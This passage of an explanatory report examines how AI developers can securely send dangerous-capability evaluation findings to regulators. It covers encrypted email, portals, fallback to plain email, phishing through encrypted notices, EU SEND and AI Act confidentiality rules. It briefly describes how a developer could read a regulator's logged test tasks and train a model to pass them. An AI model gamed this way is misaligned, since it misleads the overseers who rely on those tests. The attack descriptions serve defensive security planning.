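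The information also goes out of date. Suppose the official moves to another ministry. Their certificate may remain valid for months because the name on it is still correct. Their private key still decrypts everything the developer sent, but their successor cannot open those files unless the regulator kept a copy of the key. An account on a vendor's portal may also stay active if nobody tells the vendor that the official has left. Sign-in through the employer's account works best when someone leaves, because the regulator can close the account itself. But an official who moves to another team at the same regulator may keep the account and still be able to use it to access the findings.

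A shared team mailbox would keep working when staff change, but it makes end-to-end encryption harder. Google does not let users send client-side encrypted mail to groups, and client-side encryption does not work with delegated accounts, in which one person handles another's mail.

The RFC Editor's *Guidance on End-to-End Email Security*, which is for makers of mail programs, does not cover how people acquire keys and certificates and maintain them over time across several mail programs.

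#### Exchanging signatures first

A developer who uses Gmail's client-side encryption with a personal certificate must exchange digital signatures with an official at the regulator before encrypting messages to them. The developer sends a signed but unencrypted message, which contains the developer's certificate and public key, and the official replies with a signed message. Google says Gmail then stores the official's key automatically and makes encryption available. The two sides repeat the exchange only when one of them updates a certificate.

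Signing the email would probably fail on Friday, because the official needs a certificate that Gmail trusts and a phone set up to sign with it. It works better if the developer and the regulator try it weeks ahead, with a message that contains nothing sensitive.

An impostor can still pass this exchange by using an address one letter off the official's, obtaining a genuine certificate for it, and sending back a valid signature. The developer should therefore check the address and the certificate with the regulator in another way, such as by calling a published phone number.

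#### Encrypting to an identity

Identity-based encryption lets a sender encrypt to something already known about the recipient, such as an email address, without exchanging keys beforehand. PostGuard, a Dutch tool that began at Radboud University, uses this method for email and files. A central server, the private key generator, publishes one master public key for everybody and keeps the matching master private key secret.

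To encrypt a message M, the sender's software combines it with the master public key MPK and the recipient's identity ID:

C = Encrypt(MPK, ID, M)

The recipient's private key need not exist yet. When the recipient proves that the identity is theirs, the generator computes their key from its master private key MSK, and the recipient's software decrypts the message:

SK = Derive(MSK, ID), then M = Decrypt(SK, C)

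The developer could therefore encrypt the finding on Friday without first getting a key from the official. *MessageGuard* (2015) reports that Private Webmail, the Gmail tool from the Brigham Young studies, used the same method to reach people who had not yet installed it.

PostGuard recipients prove their identity with Yivi, a phone app that stores confirmed facts about its owner, called attributes. The recipient scans a QR code and agrees to reveal the attributes the sender requested. According to PostGuard, the generator issues a key only after that. In *Encrypted and signed file transfer with PostGuard*, Jacobs (2026) describes confidentiality in this design as "reduced to authentication".

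The protection depends on which attributes the sender chooses. The default is the email address. Shi explains that Yivi can confirm some attributes through a code or a link. If it confirms the address by sending a code there, someone who has broken into the mailbox could register the address in their own app. The sender can also require other attributes, such as a name or date of birth. An attribute for the official's position would be better still. If the regulator issued one and withdrew it when the official left, the developer could encrypt the results for whoever held the position.

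PostGuard's weak point is its central key generator. Jacobs, who helped develop PostGuard, acknowledges that someone who breaks into the generator can decrypt messages, and that authorities can demand keys from its operator. However, the generator has no access to the messages' contents, so an attacker also needs a copy of the encrypted file. Jacobs prefers this to a portal, where the operator has everything in one place. But he presents PostGuard as basic protection, suitable for writing to a family doctor, and a full biology finding needs stronger protection.

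Hensen's *Looking ahead with PostGuard* describes a trial in preparation with NotifyNL, through which the Dutch government would send citizens encrypted messages by email. At present its emails deliberately contain little information, and citizens have to go to a secure site to read the message. Hensen also lists audit trails and the ability to revoke an email among the features planned for business customers, and a developer sending findings would probably want both.

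### How does the regulator know that the report is genuine?

The regulator has to check the developer's identity too, because a false finding from an impostor could start an investigation or delay a release. Impersonation also worries ordinary email users. *Secure Email* (Reuter, Boudaoud and colleagues, 2021) found that 78% wanted to make sure nobody else could write email in their name.

The main defence is the developer's digital signature. NoSpamProxy, a maker of email security software, explains that the sender's software signs a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the text. Changing even one score would therefore make the signature check fail.

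A valid signature does not prove that the developer approved the report. An impostor can sign validly from a lookalike address, and a junior employee can sign a draft that nobody has cleared. The regulator therefore needs its own list of who may report for each developer and which certificates they use. PostGuard's sister app could also help. In Shi's example, a doctor signs an email with an attribute showing that they are a certified medical specialist. A safety lead could similarly sign with an attribute for their role.

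The official also depends on software to report the result of the check correctly. CipherMail, which makes a mail gateway, described five security issues, two of which could make unprotected messages appear signed or validated.

A signature on an email doesn't help when the official receives only a portal notice, because the portal's operator sends the notice. The official can call the developer on a known number before following the link, and a passkey will not work on a false site. If the regulator runs the portal, the developer has to sign in, as with the European Commission's EU Login accounts, and the regulator decides how strong the sign-in check must be.

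The developer should also sign the document itself, because a signature on the email stays in the mailbox when the official saves the document to a case file. If the document is signed, a colleague can still check a year later who signed it and whether anyone has altered it.

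## When does authenticating the recipient weaken the protection?

A stricter check on the recipient can expose more findings overall, even though it better protects the messages that pass through it. If an official cannot complete the check on a Friday evening, for example, the developer still has to deliver the finding and may use a route that has no check. Whether this happens often enough to outweigh the added protection depends on how many people give up on the intended route and what they do next.

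Researchers have often measured how hard encrypted email is to use, but less often what people do after giving up on it. Most of the evidence comes from universities, hospitals, drug trials and police radio.

### How hard is it to exchange encrypted email?

The question goes back to 1999, when Alma Whitten and J.D. Tygar tested PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting and signing email with public keys. Twelve people each played the coordinator of a political campaign, who had to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues in a signed and encrypted email. All twelve were experienced email users, but none could describe the difference between public-key and private-key encryption before the test.

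After 90 minutes, only a third of them had managed to sign and encrypt the message correctly. Seven at first encrypted the message with only their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read it. Three accidentally emailed the secret unencrypted, and one of these seemed to believe the program had encrypted it. Of the five who received an encrypted reply, one still could not open it after 25 minutes and another mistook the encrypted text for a key.

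A later study of Mailvelope, a newer program, found much the same. According to SC Magazine's *Modern PGP is unusable according to academic study*, researchers at Brigham Young University, where the Private Webmail studies also took place, asked ten pairs of people to write to each other securely, and one pair succeeded. BuzzFeed News adds that only one of the nine failing pairs managed to exchange public keys, and quotes a participant who said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called." A phone call can be a good fallback for a one-line conclusion, but it is impractical for 40 pages of transcripts and scores.

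Laboratory tests use beginners and invented secrets. *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (Stransky, Wiese and colleagues, 2022) examined 27 years of real email at a large university, with 37,089 users and 81.6 million messages. Only 5.46% of the users had ever used PGP or S/MIME, the standard that relies on personal certificates. About 50,000 messages, or 0.06%, were encrypted.

S/MIME users who had already exchanged certificates, the hardest part of the work, on average encrypted only 3.36% of the emails they sent each other. People who used several mail programs also encrypted less, and Stransky and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of managing keys. The 3.36% figure counts every email, and most university email needs no encryption, so it is not a failure rate. But it shows that setting up the keys does not by itself make people use them.

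Some people never reach the stage of dealing with keys. In a survey and a test with 12 participants, Reuter and colleagues found that more than 60% did not know such encryption tools existed.

Neal (2021) argues that people with a pressing need can use encrypted email successfully, in reply to the security specialist Thomas Ptacek, who had told everyone to stop using it. Neal cites a study of the Panama Papers, an investigation in which journalists shared a huge leak of financial records. He was writing for a project that develops PGP-compatible software, so he has an interest in the outcome, but his example is relevant because a safety team and a regulator resemble those journalists more than they resemble Whitten and Tygar's volunteers. The team and the regulator know each other's names, write repeatedly and have a strong reason to take care.

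Strong motivation is not always enough to keep communications secure. A researcher quoted by Nextgov described the federal agents who unknowingly broadcast their operations on P25 radios as "trained and motivated users". Motivation may get people through the setup, but it cannot help them if their key is missing when they need it.

### The plain copy and the easy password

The simplest exposure occurs when the official replies that the message won't open and asks for an ordinary attachment, and the developer, facing a deadline, sends one. An impostor could write the same reply, so a developer who gets used to granting such requests also becomes easier to deceive.

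This path is highly plausible, but there is little evidence on how often recipients make such requests. The closest measurement is from the P25 radios, where missing or expired keys caused about half of the unencrypted transmissions. An email to five officials could lose its protection in the same way if only four of them have certificates.

There is better evidence that senders choose a weak method that everyone can use. In *How Strong are Passwords Used to Protect Personal Health Information*, El Emam, Moreau and Jonker (2011) examined 15 password-protected files that people in four Canadian clinical trials had emailed. The trials kept their data in electronic systems with individual accounts, but the files came from exchanges with outsiders, such as statisticians, who had no account.

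The researchers ran commercial password-recovery software on each file for up to 24 hours and recovered 14 of the 15 passwords. The passwords included words such as "ottawa", "cobra" and "nissan". Thirteen of the opened files contained health information, and the files held more than 10,000 patient records. The files also used old default encryption that an attacker could break without guessing the password.

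Current software encrypts files much better, but it cannot protect a file with a password as weak as "cobra". Fifteen files are a small sample, and they probably overstate how secure trials are, because only four of the 15 trials the researchers approached took part, presumably those most comfortable with their own security.

Interviews with 20 trial coordinators showed that they accepted the weak method because they thought a password made it all right to email a data file. They rarely encrypted the follow-up questions and answers about individual patients. A regulator could easily send follow-up questions about a transcript unencrypted too, because a short question feels less sensitive than the file it quotes.

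### Shared logins and assistants

Suppose the regulator has a biology team of five and the developer's portal has approved one of them. The other four need the finding on Monday morning. They can each apply for an account or use their colleague's.

The trial coordinators described something similar on their shared drives, where one password often protected all the files and all the staff who needed them knew it. Many sites had no formal process for changing passwords when somebody left, and people generally stayed on the access list after the trial ended. El Emam and colleagues point out that the file formats encouraged this, because each file could have only one password.

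Hospitals have the same problem with individual accounts. In the interview study *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, five members of the support team said that staff shared their login details. Most interviewees denied doing so, and the researchers never saw it happen. Those who explained the practice blamed a lack of time or free computers. This evidence is second-hand, but staff have good reason not to admit to breaking hospital policy.

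*The role of undergraduate medical students training in respect for patient confidentiality* reports that more than half of the medical students in a Spanish survey had used a health professional's password to open patient records, despite restrictions on their access. Over 90% knew that the duty of confidentiality covered those records, but 43.3% had copies of patient-identifying reports outside the healthcare environment. The students still needed the records for their training when their access was restricted.

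When several people share an official's login, the portal records that official's name no matter who opens the finding. The developer can no longer tell whether only people who need to know are opening it, and removing one person's access means changing the password for everyone.

An assistant who handles a senior official's mail creates the same difficulty. If only the official can sign in, the easiest solution is for the official to give the assistant the password and read out the sign-in code. Direct evidence from government offices is lacking, but relatives who help patients with their online medical records are a reasonable comparison. *Patient Portals Fail to Collect Structured Information About Who Else is Involved* reports that some health systems make it so hard to give relatives their own access that patients and relatives bypass the process.

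The usual remedy is a separate login for the helper. Clinicians and staff interviewed for *Users’ perspectives on a demonstration to increase shared access* thought helpers should log in as themselves rather than under another person's name. But they disagreed about whether this helped privacy, partly because an abusive relative could misuse a legitimate login too. Giving an assistant a separate account would make the portal's records accurate, but the assistant probably doesn't need to read the transcripts. An account that shows only that a finding has arrived would let the assistant alert the official without opening the finding.

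### Links, keys and certificates that expire

A time limit on a link can shut out the legitimate recipient before it stops a thief. According to CNSIT's *Avanan Email Security*, a guide for outside recipients of emails sent through one encrypted service, a link works for 10 hours by default. If the developer sends a notice at 6 p.m. on Friday, the link expires at 4 a.m. on Saturday.

Because the link expires after 10 hours, an official who first opens the email on Monday has to request a new link, open a second email, ask for a code and wait for a third email. All three emails go to the same mailbox, and an intruder with access to it could take the same steps. The 10-hour limit adds little to the protection the code already gives, and it gives the official another reason to ask for an attachment instead.

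The radios provide the strongest evidence on expiry. Many agencies changed their encryption keys monthly or even weekly, a habit from the military, where an enemy may capture a radio. The system for distributing new keys over the air was unreliable, so users often had no current key. Blaze and colleagues concluded that in police work, where captured radios are rare, changing keys so often produced "less security, not more". They advised agencies to keep the same keys until a radio was lost or stolen, and to keep equipment in the field for reloading accidentally erased keys.

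A regulator should not follow that advice in full, because officials change jobs far more often than criminals capture radios. It can still renew certificates weeks before they expire, and the developer can check them before it has an urgent finding to send.

A certificate that has not expired may still be useless to the sender if the sender's mail program does not trust the authority that issued it. For *S/MINE*, Öndarö, Kaspereit and colleagues (2025) collected more than 41 million certificates from public address books, of which 38 million met the requirements for use in email. Many came from authorities that common mail programs do not trust by default. The *Minutes of SMCWG December 3, 2025* (2025) of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body that sets rules for certificates, put the publicly trusted share at about 20%.

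If the official's certificate is one of the others, the developer's mail program may reject it until an administrator adds the authority that issued it. An administrator can do this in minutes, but may not be available on a Friday evening. The study counted certificates, including expired ones, rather than failed messages, so it shows that this obstacle exists but not how often it leads people to abandon encryption.

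### Notices that look like phishing

Portal notices require people to click a link in an unexpected email and then sign in, which security training teaches them not to do. Attackers have exploited this, some by sending genuine encrypted messages.

Trustwave's *Microsoft Encrypted Restricted Permission Messages Deliver Phishing* describes attacks from May 2023. In one, attackers took over a Microsoft 365 account at a payments company and used it to send an encrypted message to another company's billing staff. The notice about the message was real, and its link led to Microsoft's own site, where the recipient could sign in or request a one-time code. The decrypted message showed what looked like a shared document. Two more clicks led to a fake Microsoft sign-in page that collected passwords. The page's domain name resembled the sender's.

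Encryption helped the attackers by hiding the malicious links from the software that scans incoming mail. The victim had also just passed a genuine identity check, which probably made the next sign-in page look normal. *New phishing tactic* (2025), USC's warning to its staff and students, describes the same method two years later, again with a one-time code before the fake page.

These reports document the attack well, but they do not record how many people gave away their passwords. They also do not show that people who receive many legitimate notices click more readily on false ones, though this is plausible.

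The defences against this attack can also block a real finding. Trustwave advises organisations to consider blocking or inspecting such encrypted attachments from outside, and to teach staff not to unlock unexpected messages. The Friday finding is just such a message, so a careful official would leave it unopened, and a mail system set up on this advice might never deliver it. USC recommends checking with the sender through a separate channel, which works only if the official already has a phone number for the developer. A developer should therefore tell the regulator in advance which service it uses and what that service's notices look like.

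### Findings that nobody writes down

A sender who expects trouble with the secure channel may put less in the message. A developer's safety lead might give the conclusion over the phone and leave out the transcripts, or write "strong results on the second task set" because a fuller sentence would need encryption. Less material can leak, but the regulator cannot verify the claim, and nobody has a proper record of what the developer reported.

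The least documented path is senders withholding material because the sign-in is tiresome. Some US banks stopped sending files to their regulator, but they did so because attackers had broken into its email. Omissions also leave no trace in a mail archive, so a study like the one by Stransky and colleagues could not detect them.

### When does the stronger method lose?

A simple calculation shows how the burden can outweigh the protection. The figures are invented. Let p be the share of messages exposed when people use the intended method, q the share exposed when they send plain email, and f the share of recipients who fall back to plain email. If every recipient gets the same number of messages, total exposure is:

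E = (1 − f) × p + f × q

Suppose a strong method exposes 0.1% of the messages sent through it, but 20% of recipients fall back to plain email, which exposes 5%. The strong method contributes 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.08% and email contributes 0.2 × 5% = 1%, so total exposure is 1.08%, nearly all of it from recipients who use email.

A weaker method exposes 0.5% of messages, five times as many as the stronger one, but is so easy that only 1% of recipients fall back to an alternative that exposes 5%. Its total is 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.55%, which is roughly half the stronger method's total when fallback is included.

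The strong method is better only if its fallback rate stays below about 9%. Its exposure rises from 0.1% to 5% as the fallback rate goes from 0 to 100%. The weaker method's exposure is 0.545% before rounding, so the two methods are equal when 0.1 + 4.9f = 0.545, where f is the fallback rate. This gives f = 0.091.

That limit depends heavily on how dangerous plain email is. In the table, the other figures stay the same.

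| Exposure by plain email | Weaker method's total | Strong method wins if fallback is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.51% | 45% |
| 5% | 0.55% | 9% |
| 20% | 0.70% | 3% |

A demanding method can still improve protection overall when many users abandon it for plain email, as long as plain email is fairly safe. If plain email is very dangerous, even a few people using it can cancel the benefit, so the most sensitive findings need a method that almost nobody abandons.

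### What the calculation leaves out

The biggest omission is a targeted attacker. The figures assume that messages are exposed by accident at a steady rate, but someone who wants an unreleased model's biology results may already have access to the official's mailbox. If the weaker method is a link with an emailed code, that intruder can open every message sent with it. With the strong method, the intruder can read mainly the 20% of messages sent as plain email.

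The strong method becomes better once the chance of an intruder in the mailbox exceeds about 0.7%, or one in 150. This assumes that the earlier figures cover every other danger and that an intruder sees all plain email and all messages protected only by an emailed code. A regulator that handles dangerous-capability findings should probably assume a higher chance than that, so the argument for easier methods is stronger for routine correspondence than for transcripts and elicitation methods.

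An attacker can also cause the fallback. The radio researchers described how an attacker could jam only the encrypted transmissions, so that users would think encryption had broken and switch it off. Similarly, someone seeking evaluation findings could lock the official's portal account by repeatedly entering wrong passwords, then wait for the developer to send the findings as an attachment.

The calculation also counts every message as equally harmful. The 1.08% overstates the damage if people fall back to plain email only for meeting invitations, but it could understate the damage if they do so mainly when they are in a hurry, because those emails may contain the most urgent findings. The calculation leaves out delay too, so a method that protects a finding perfectly but delivers it after the model's release would get a perfect score.

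### Enrolling before it is urgent

Much of the burden of authenticating a recipient comes from the first use. A developer deals with a small number of regulators, often through the same officials, so both sides can register accounts and exchange certificates when neither is busy. If enrolment takes an hour and the two sides then exchange 40 messages, it adds a minute and a half per message. Whitten and Tygar's volunteers, by contrast, had to learn everything at once, with no one to show them how.

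Getting the certificate can still be tedious. In *Analysis of the S/MIME ecosystem*, a talk at the open-source software conference FOSDEM, researchers described buying email certificates from all ten vendors that Mozilla's software trusted. They timed each purchase, counted the clicks, and found no vendor satisfactory. They proposed issuing the certificates automatically, using a protocol that websites already use to get theirs, and built a prototype for the mail program Thunderbird.

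Enrolment would have solved the Friday problem if the official had completed it beforehand on the phone they were carrying. It also fails if the enrolled official is on holiday and the deputy has never signed in, so the regulator should enrol at least two people and have each of them open a harmless test message on their phone. The university figures show that people who had exchanged certificates still rarely encrypted, so the channel should also encrypt by default once enrolment is complete.

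### Making the strong method easier

Stronger methods don't necessarily demand more work. A passkey needs only a fingerprint or PIN, and signing in through an employer's account gives the official no new password to remember. If such a method kept its own exposure at 0.1% and reduced fallback from 20% to 2%, total exposure would fall from 1.08% to about 0.2%, below the weaker method's 0.55%. Officials would also have much less reason to share an account if they could open their own in seconds.

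Both methods need preparation. The portal could let the official create a passkey on Friday after clicking the emailed link, but that first sign-in would be only as secure as the mailbox. Employer sign-in needs an agreement in advance, and the regulator has to let staff use it from a phone. With either method, the second finding is easier to deliver safely than the first.

### Forbidding plain email

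A developer can also set its mail system to block unencrypted findings, which prevents exposure but can delay delivery. If the official cannot open the protected message until nine on Monday morning, the finding arrives 63 hours after the safety team finished it. The model is due for release that week, so the regulator may have only a day or two to respond.

The ban does not have to work perfectly. In the example, 20% of recipients would have fallen back to plain email. If those who obey the ban eventually receive the finding by the strong method, that method still protects better than the weaker one as long as fewer than about 45% of that group get round the ban. But those who get round it may use a private messaging account or a personal email address, which may be less secure than the plain email it replaces, and the developer's records will not show that they did.

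A second protected route reduces the temptation to fall back on plain email. *LDAP Expansion and S/MIME Advances Target Daily Certificate Challenges*, a product announcement from the vendor Echoworx, describes a system that looks for the recipient's certificate and can send the message through a secure portal if it finds none. If that portal exposes 0.5% of messages, compared with 5% for plain email, total exposure falls from 1.08% to 0.18%. A targeted attacker would still aim for the portal because its check is weaker.

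On Friday such a system would find no certificate for the official and send them a link, which they could open on their phone with an emailed code. The regulator would have the document that evening, but a full biology finding should have a stronger check. The developer could instead send only the first page, with its bare threshold statement, through the portal. The scores, tasks and transcripts would follow on Monday, once somebody at the regulator had confirmed the official's identity and helped them enrol. Splitting the file would take the developer a few minutes, and the approach works only if the regulator has agreed to accept findings in parts.

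## How do developers send model reports to the European Commission?

The European Commission runs its own secure channel for receiving model reports. Developers enrol on its document platform, EU SEND, and upload their reports there for officials to collect. This avoids the problem in the Friday case, where the developer has to reach an official who has never set up a secure way to receive anything.

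### What developers have to send

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the most advanced of the models that can do many different tasks. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises these developers. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers must use EU SEND for documents related to their obligations, including:

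- notifications that a model poses systemic risk, under Articles 51(2) and 52(2) of the Act
- requests for the Commission to reassess a model's status, under Article 52(5)
- reports of serious incidents, under Article 55(1)(c)
- the safety framework and the model report, under Measures 1.4 and 7.7 of the Code of Practice
- from developers that have not signed the Code, an account of how they intend to comply with the Act.

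The model report is the document most likely to contain findings about dangerous capabilities, although an incident report could also describe how someone misused a model. The Code is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, as the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. But a developer that signs the Code must send its model reports through the platform. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

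The instruction to use EU SEND is fairly new. In August 2025, the Commission was telling developers who had to notify it of a systemic-risk model to contact the AI Office by email. That instruction appears in *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a copy of the Commission's page from that month kept by SCAI, an AI centre at Sorbonne University. It covered the first contact, and developers may have sent the notifications themselves another way.

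### A submission, step by step

The Commission's competition department, DG Competition, has published more about EU SEND than the AI Office has. The Commission's *EU SEND*, a page for companies in competition cases, says the platform replaced eTrustEx on 11 November 2023. DG Competition's instructions and the eTrustEx manuals together show what a submission involves, though the AI Office may have set up some steps differently.

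The developer first has to register. In eTrustEx, the platform's administrator created a "party" for each side. A party could be an organisation, part of an organisation or a single project. The administrator also appointed someone in each party who could add colleagues without asking the Commission.

The developer's safety lead then signs in through EU Login, the Commission's sign-in service, with a password and a second factor. The European Commission's *EU Login and Two-Factors Authentication (2FA) User Guide for External Users* (2021) listed three second factors for people outside the Commission. The recommended one sends a notification to an app on the user's phone, where the user types a PIN. In another, the user scans a QR code with the app and copies the code that the app displays. The third is a text message. The Commission requires a second factor on all its systems that handle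 what it calls sensitive non-classified information.

None of the three methods appears to be phishing-resistant, because a fake sign-in page could relay the code or trigger a real notification for the user to approve. The guide is five years old, so the available methods may have changed. A developer should use a hardware key or a passkey if EU Login now accepts one.

Once signed in, the safety lead picks the recipient, writes a subject and adds the files. In eTrustEx, the sender clicked once to upload the files, saw whether each had succeeded or failed, and then clicked again to send them. DG Competition also makes senders fill in a transmittal form.

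The platform checks each file with a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents. If the number differs after the transfer, the file has changed. eTrustEx put "UNTRUSTED_" in front of the name of any file that failed the check, and its manual told the recipient to contact the sender. Checksums reliably catch accidental damage, but they don't catch an attacker who can replace both the file and its checksum, which a digital signature guards against.

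Finally, the sender gets a receipt. In merger cases, the European Commission sends an automated, timestamped acknowledgement. A merger notification counts as received the same day only if it arrives before 17:00, or before 16:00 on a Friday, so a file uploaded later on a Friday would count as received on Monday. Acknowledgements in eTrustEx were digitally signed so that senders could prove what they had submitted, but senders were responsible for storing them.

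### Encryption fixed by agreement

Before two parties could exchange messages on eTrustEx, the platform's administrator had to create an "interchange agreement" between them, which opened the channel and set its level of protection. The European Commission's *eTrustEx* (2019), a user manual, lists two levels of confidentiality: level 0, which requires no encryption, and level 2, which requires it. At level 2, the platform encrypted every message automatically. The agreement also made digital signatures either optional or mandatory.

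This is rule-triggered encryption based only on the sender and recipient. It moves the risk from many small decisions by the sender to one large decision by an administrator. A safety lead who had to remember a keyword 40 times might expose one message, while an administrator who chose the wrong level would leave all 40 without message encryption. The platform's secure web connections would still encrypt the messages in transit, but its operator could read the stored files.

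The agreement also made it less likely that a file would go to the wrong recipient. Senders could write only to parties that had an agreement with their own party, so an autocomplete error could not send the file to anyone else. A sender could still pick the wrong department from the list.

As in ordinary email, a revealing subject line could give away the finding, because recipients saw it in the inbox before they decrypted anything and it became part of the downloaded archive's file name.

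### Who could open a message

Files were encrypted to the recipient's key, so to open them the recipient had to sign in with an EU Login account, select a certificate file on their own computer and type its password. If they selected the wrong certificate, the platform cancelled the download. This kept the files unreadable to an intruder who had stolen only the account, but it also meant that officials could not read them at home if they had left the certificate on an office computer.

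Messages were addressed to parties rather than to individuals, and every user in a party saw all of its messages. A deputy can therefore open the finding, which removes the main reason to share a login. But if the whole AI Office were one party, staff who handle only copyright questions would see a biology transcript. Restricting findings to the staff who need them therefore depends on how narrowly the administrator defines the parties. A separate party for biology findings, with its own certificate, would keep most colleagues out. But everyone in that party would need access to the same private key, so somebody would have to replace the key whenever a member left.

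When a recipient opened a signed message, eTrustEx prompted them to choose whether to trust the sender's certificate. The options were "Yes", "Always trust" and "No", and choosing "Always trust" turned off the prompt for later messages from that party. Under the manual, the recipient was responsible for this decision. An official who clicked "Always trust" out of habit would have lost the chance to notice a new or suspicious certificate, although an impostor would still have needed access to the developer's account to send anything. Officials could have verified the certificate before answering if they had asked the developer for its details in advance.

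Attachments on the platform expired after 12 weeks, which reduces what a later intruder can find there. But a regulator that needs an attachment for longer has to save a copy, which the platform does not protect.

### Which features does EU SEND have today?

EU SEND probably inherited much of this design. The European Commission's *eTrustEx WEB Component Offering Description* (2019) already used the name "EU Send" for the version of eTrustEx that the Commission hosted for EU institutions. When DG Competition changed platforms in 2023, it moved users' accounts and access rights across automatically, but some settings may have changed. The table compares the old platform with DG Competition's published summary of the new one. A dash means the summary does not mention the feature.

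| | eTrustEx in 2019 | EU SEND |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | None or mandatory, fixed by agreement | Supported, with no detail on who holds the keys |
| Sign-in | EU Login | EU Login with a second factor |
| Check for altered files | Checksums and digital signatures | Checksums |
| Record of the exchange | Logs, signed acknowledgements, read status | "Traceability" |
| Inbox shared by a whole party | Yes | – |
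| Expiry of attachments | 12 weeks, adjustable | – |
| Size limits | 500 MB a file, 5 GB a message | 100 MB a file, 4 GB in total, for competition cases |

The row on encryption matters most for a dangerous-capability finding. The European Commission says EU SEND protects the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of what developers send. This could mean end-to-end encryption, or that the Commission's servers encrypt the files and hold the keys. In the second case, an intruder with administrator rights could read every developer's model reports in one place. A developer should ask the AI Office which arrangement its channel uses before sending the first transcript.

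### Who does the extra work?

When a developer rents a portal from a vendor, the regulator's staff have to create accounts, and they may give up. EU SEND puts most of the work on the developer, which has to register, set up EU Login on its employees' phones and perhaps obtain certificates. The developer has more reason to finish the process because it has a legal duty to report, and it cannot treat sending an email instead as fulfilling that duty. The share of findings that go astray because someone switches to another channel is therefore probably lower than with a vendor's portal, though no published figures confirm this.

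When the Commission replies, the developer becomes the recipient. If an official used eTrustEx to send a two-line question about what a tester meant on page 23, the developer's staff would get an email with a link, then have to sign in with a second factor and possibly select a certificate to read it. They would then be as tempted as any official to share a login or to ask for ordinary email next time.

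Officials may also be tempted to use email. The European Commission still lists it as a way to submit documents in merger cases, with a warning that it is not encrypted and is less secure. On its page, the AI Office tells developers that they must use EU SEND, but it does not say how officials will send their questions.

A developer enrolled in EU SEND could upload all 40 pages at five past six on Friday evening, and the file would wait on the platform instead of in somebody's mailbox. The official would still have to sign in from a phone, and if the AI Office's channel encrypts files to a certificate, the phone would need that certificate too. The eTrustEx support desk closed at six on working days. The safety lead could phone the official to say that a document is waiting, which reveals very little, but somebody with access would still have to be on duty to read it.

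### When the platform cannot take the file

DG Competition limits each submission to 100 MB per file and 4 GB in total. A 40-page report fits easily within these limits, but an evaluation with thousands of long transcripts may not. DG Competition tells companies with more than 4 GB to split the submission or send a physical storage device.

DG Competition's version of EU SEND also rejects zip and 7z archives, which people often use to password-protect groups of files. If the AI Office does the same, a developer that does not trust the platform's encryption cannot add a second layer by sending a password-protected archive. Officials also will not open links in the message field. That rule protects the Commission from phishing and stops a developer from keeping the transcripts on its own server and sending only a link.

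If EU SEND is unavailable in a foreign-subsidy case, the European Commission may agree to accept a storage device delivered by hand or registered post. The instructions require a digital signature on the documents but do not tell the sender to encrypt the device. If a courier lost an unencrypted drive of biology transcripts, the leak would be worse than those caused by most misdirected emails, so a developer sending a drive should encrypt it and give the official the passphrase by phone. Hand delivery also requires the office to be open. DG Competition's office in Brussels closed to deliveries for the first two weeks of August 2026, although electronic submissions continued.

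### What must the Commission do with a finding?

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential. It protects trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests, so it covers both harms that a leaked finding can cause. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures, though the article doesn't specify which measures are adequate, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

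The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets more detailed rules for when the Commission tests a model itself or opens a case that could end in a fine. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation does not cover routine submission of model reports, so for most reports developers have only Article 78 and the AI Office's instructions to follow.

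### Tests run by the Commission and its experts

When the Commission evaluates a model, the most sensitive information may pass from the Commission to the developer. The regulation lets the Commission demand access to the model, including its weights and source code. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. If logging stayed on, the developer could read the test tasks in its logs and later train a model to pass them, a danger that Shevlane and colleagues warned of. But logs also help a developer detect intruders. If an attacker used an evaluator's stolen login while logging was off, the developer might have no record of what the attacker did.

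The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. Under Article 3, experts must commit to protecting the confidentiality and integrity of the sensitive information they receive. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether that person has, or has access to, security protocols. The expert must keep appropriate protocols in place throughout the appointment, and the Commission may end the appointment if they don't. Experts must also follow Article 78's duties on cybersecurity and data deletion, and the duty of professional secrecy in the EU treaties.

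These rules rely more on promises than on detailed requirements. The regulation does not name a security standard, require an inspection of the expert's systems or require transcripts to stay on the Commission's own machines. A small research group with a written security policy might satisfy the Commission, even though a state-backed attacker would find it an easier target than the Commission itself. The attacker could then obtain a developer's finding by breaching the least protected expert who holds a copy.

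### Who sees the evidence in a fine case?

If the Commission plans to fine a developer, that developer has a right to see the evidence, some of which may come from other companies. For example, if the Commission is investigating developer B and has put developer A's biology results in the case file for comparison, B's right to defend itself conflicts with A's interest in keeping the results secret.

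Article 8 of the European Commission's regulation gives B two kinds of access. B receives every document mentioned in the Commission's preliminary findings, with confidential passages removed. Only a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts receive the unredacted file. B must give the Commission their names in advance, they may not be B's employees, and they may show the documents only to people who have signed the same terms. The Commission decides how long the access lasts and whether the advisers read the documents electronically or at its premises. For a transcript that contains a working protocol, the Commission's premises would be safer, because sending the file to a law firm exposes it to another mail system and another set of staff.

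If an adviser goes to work for B or one of its competitors during the investigation or within three years of its end, both the adviser and the company must tell the Commission. The adviser must also give an assurance that they no longer have access to the confidential documents, though they could still remember an elicitation method described in them.

The Commission can withhold or partly redact a document even from the outside advisers, but only in exceptional circumstances. It must weigh the document's importance to the defence against the harm that disclosure would do to the company that submitted it. This test fits trade secrets better than dangerous capabilities. If a leaked transcript helped somebody make a pathogen, the public would suffer far more than developer A. The Commission could still take that harm into account because Article 78 protects public security, but it could do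 so more easily if Article 8 named the harm.

### Claiming that something is confidential

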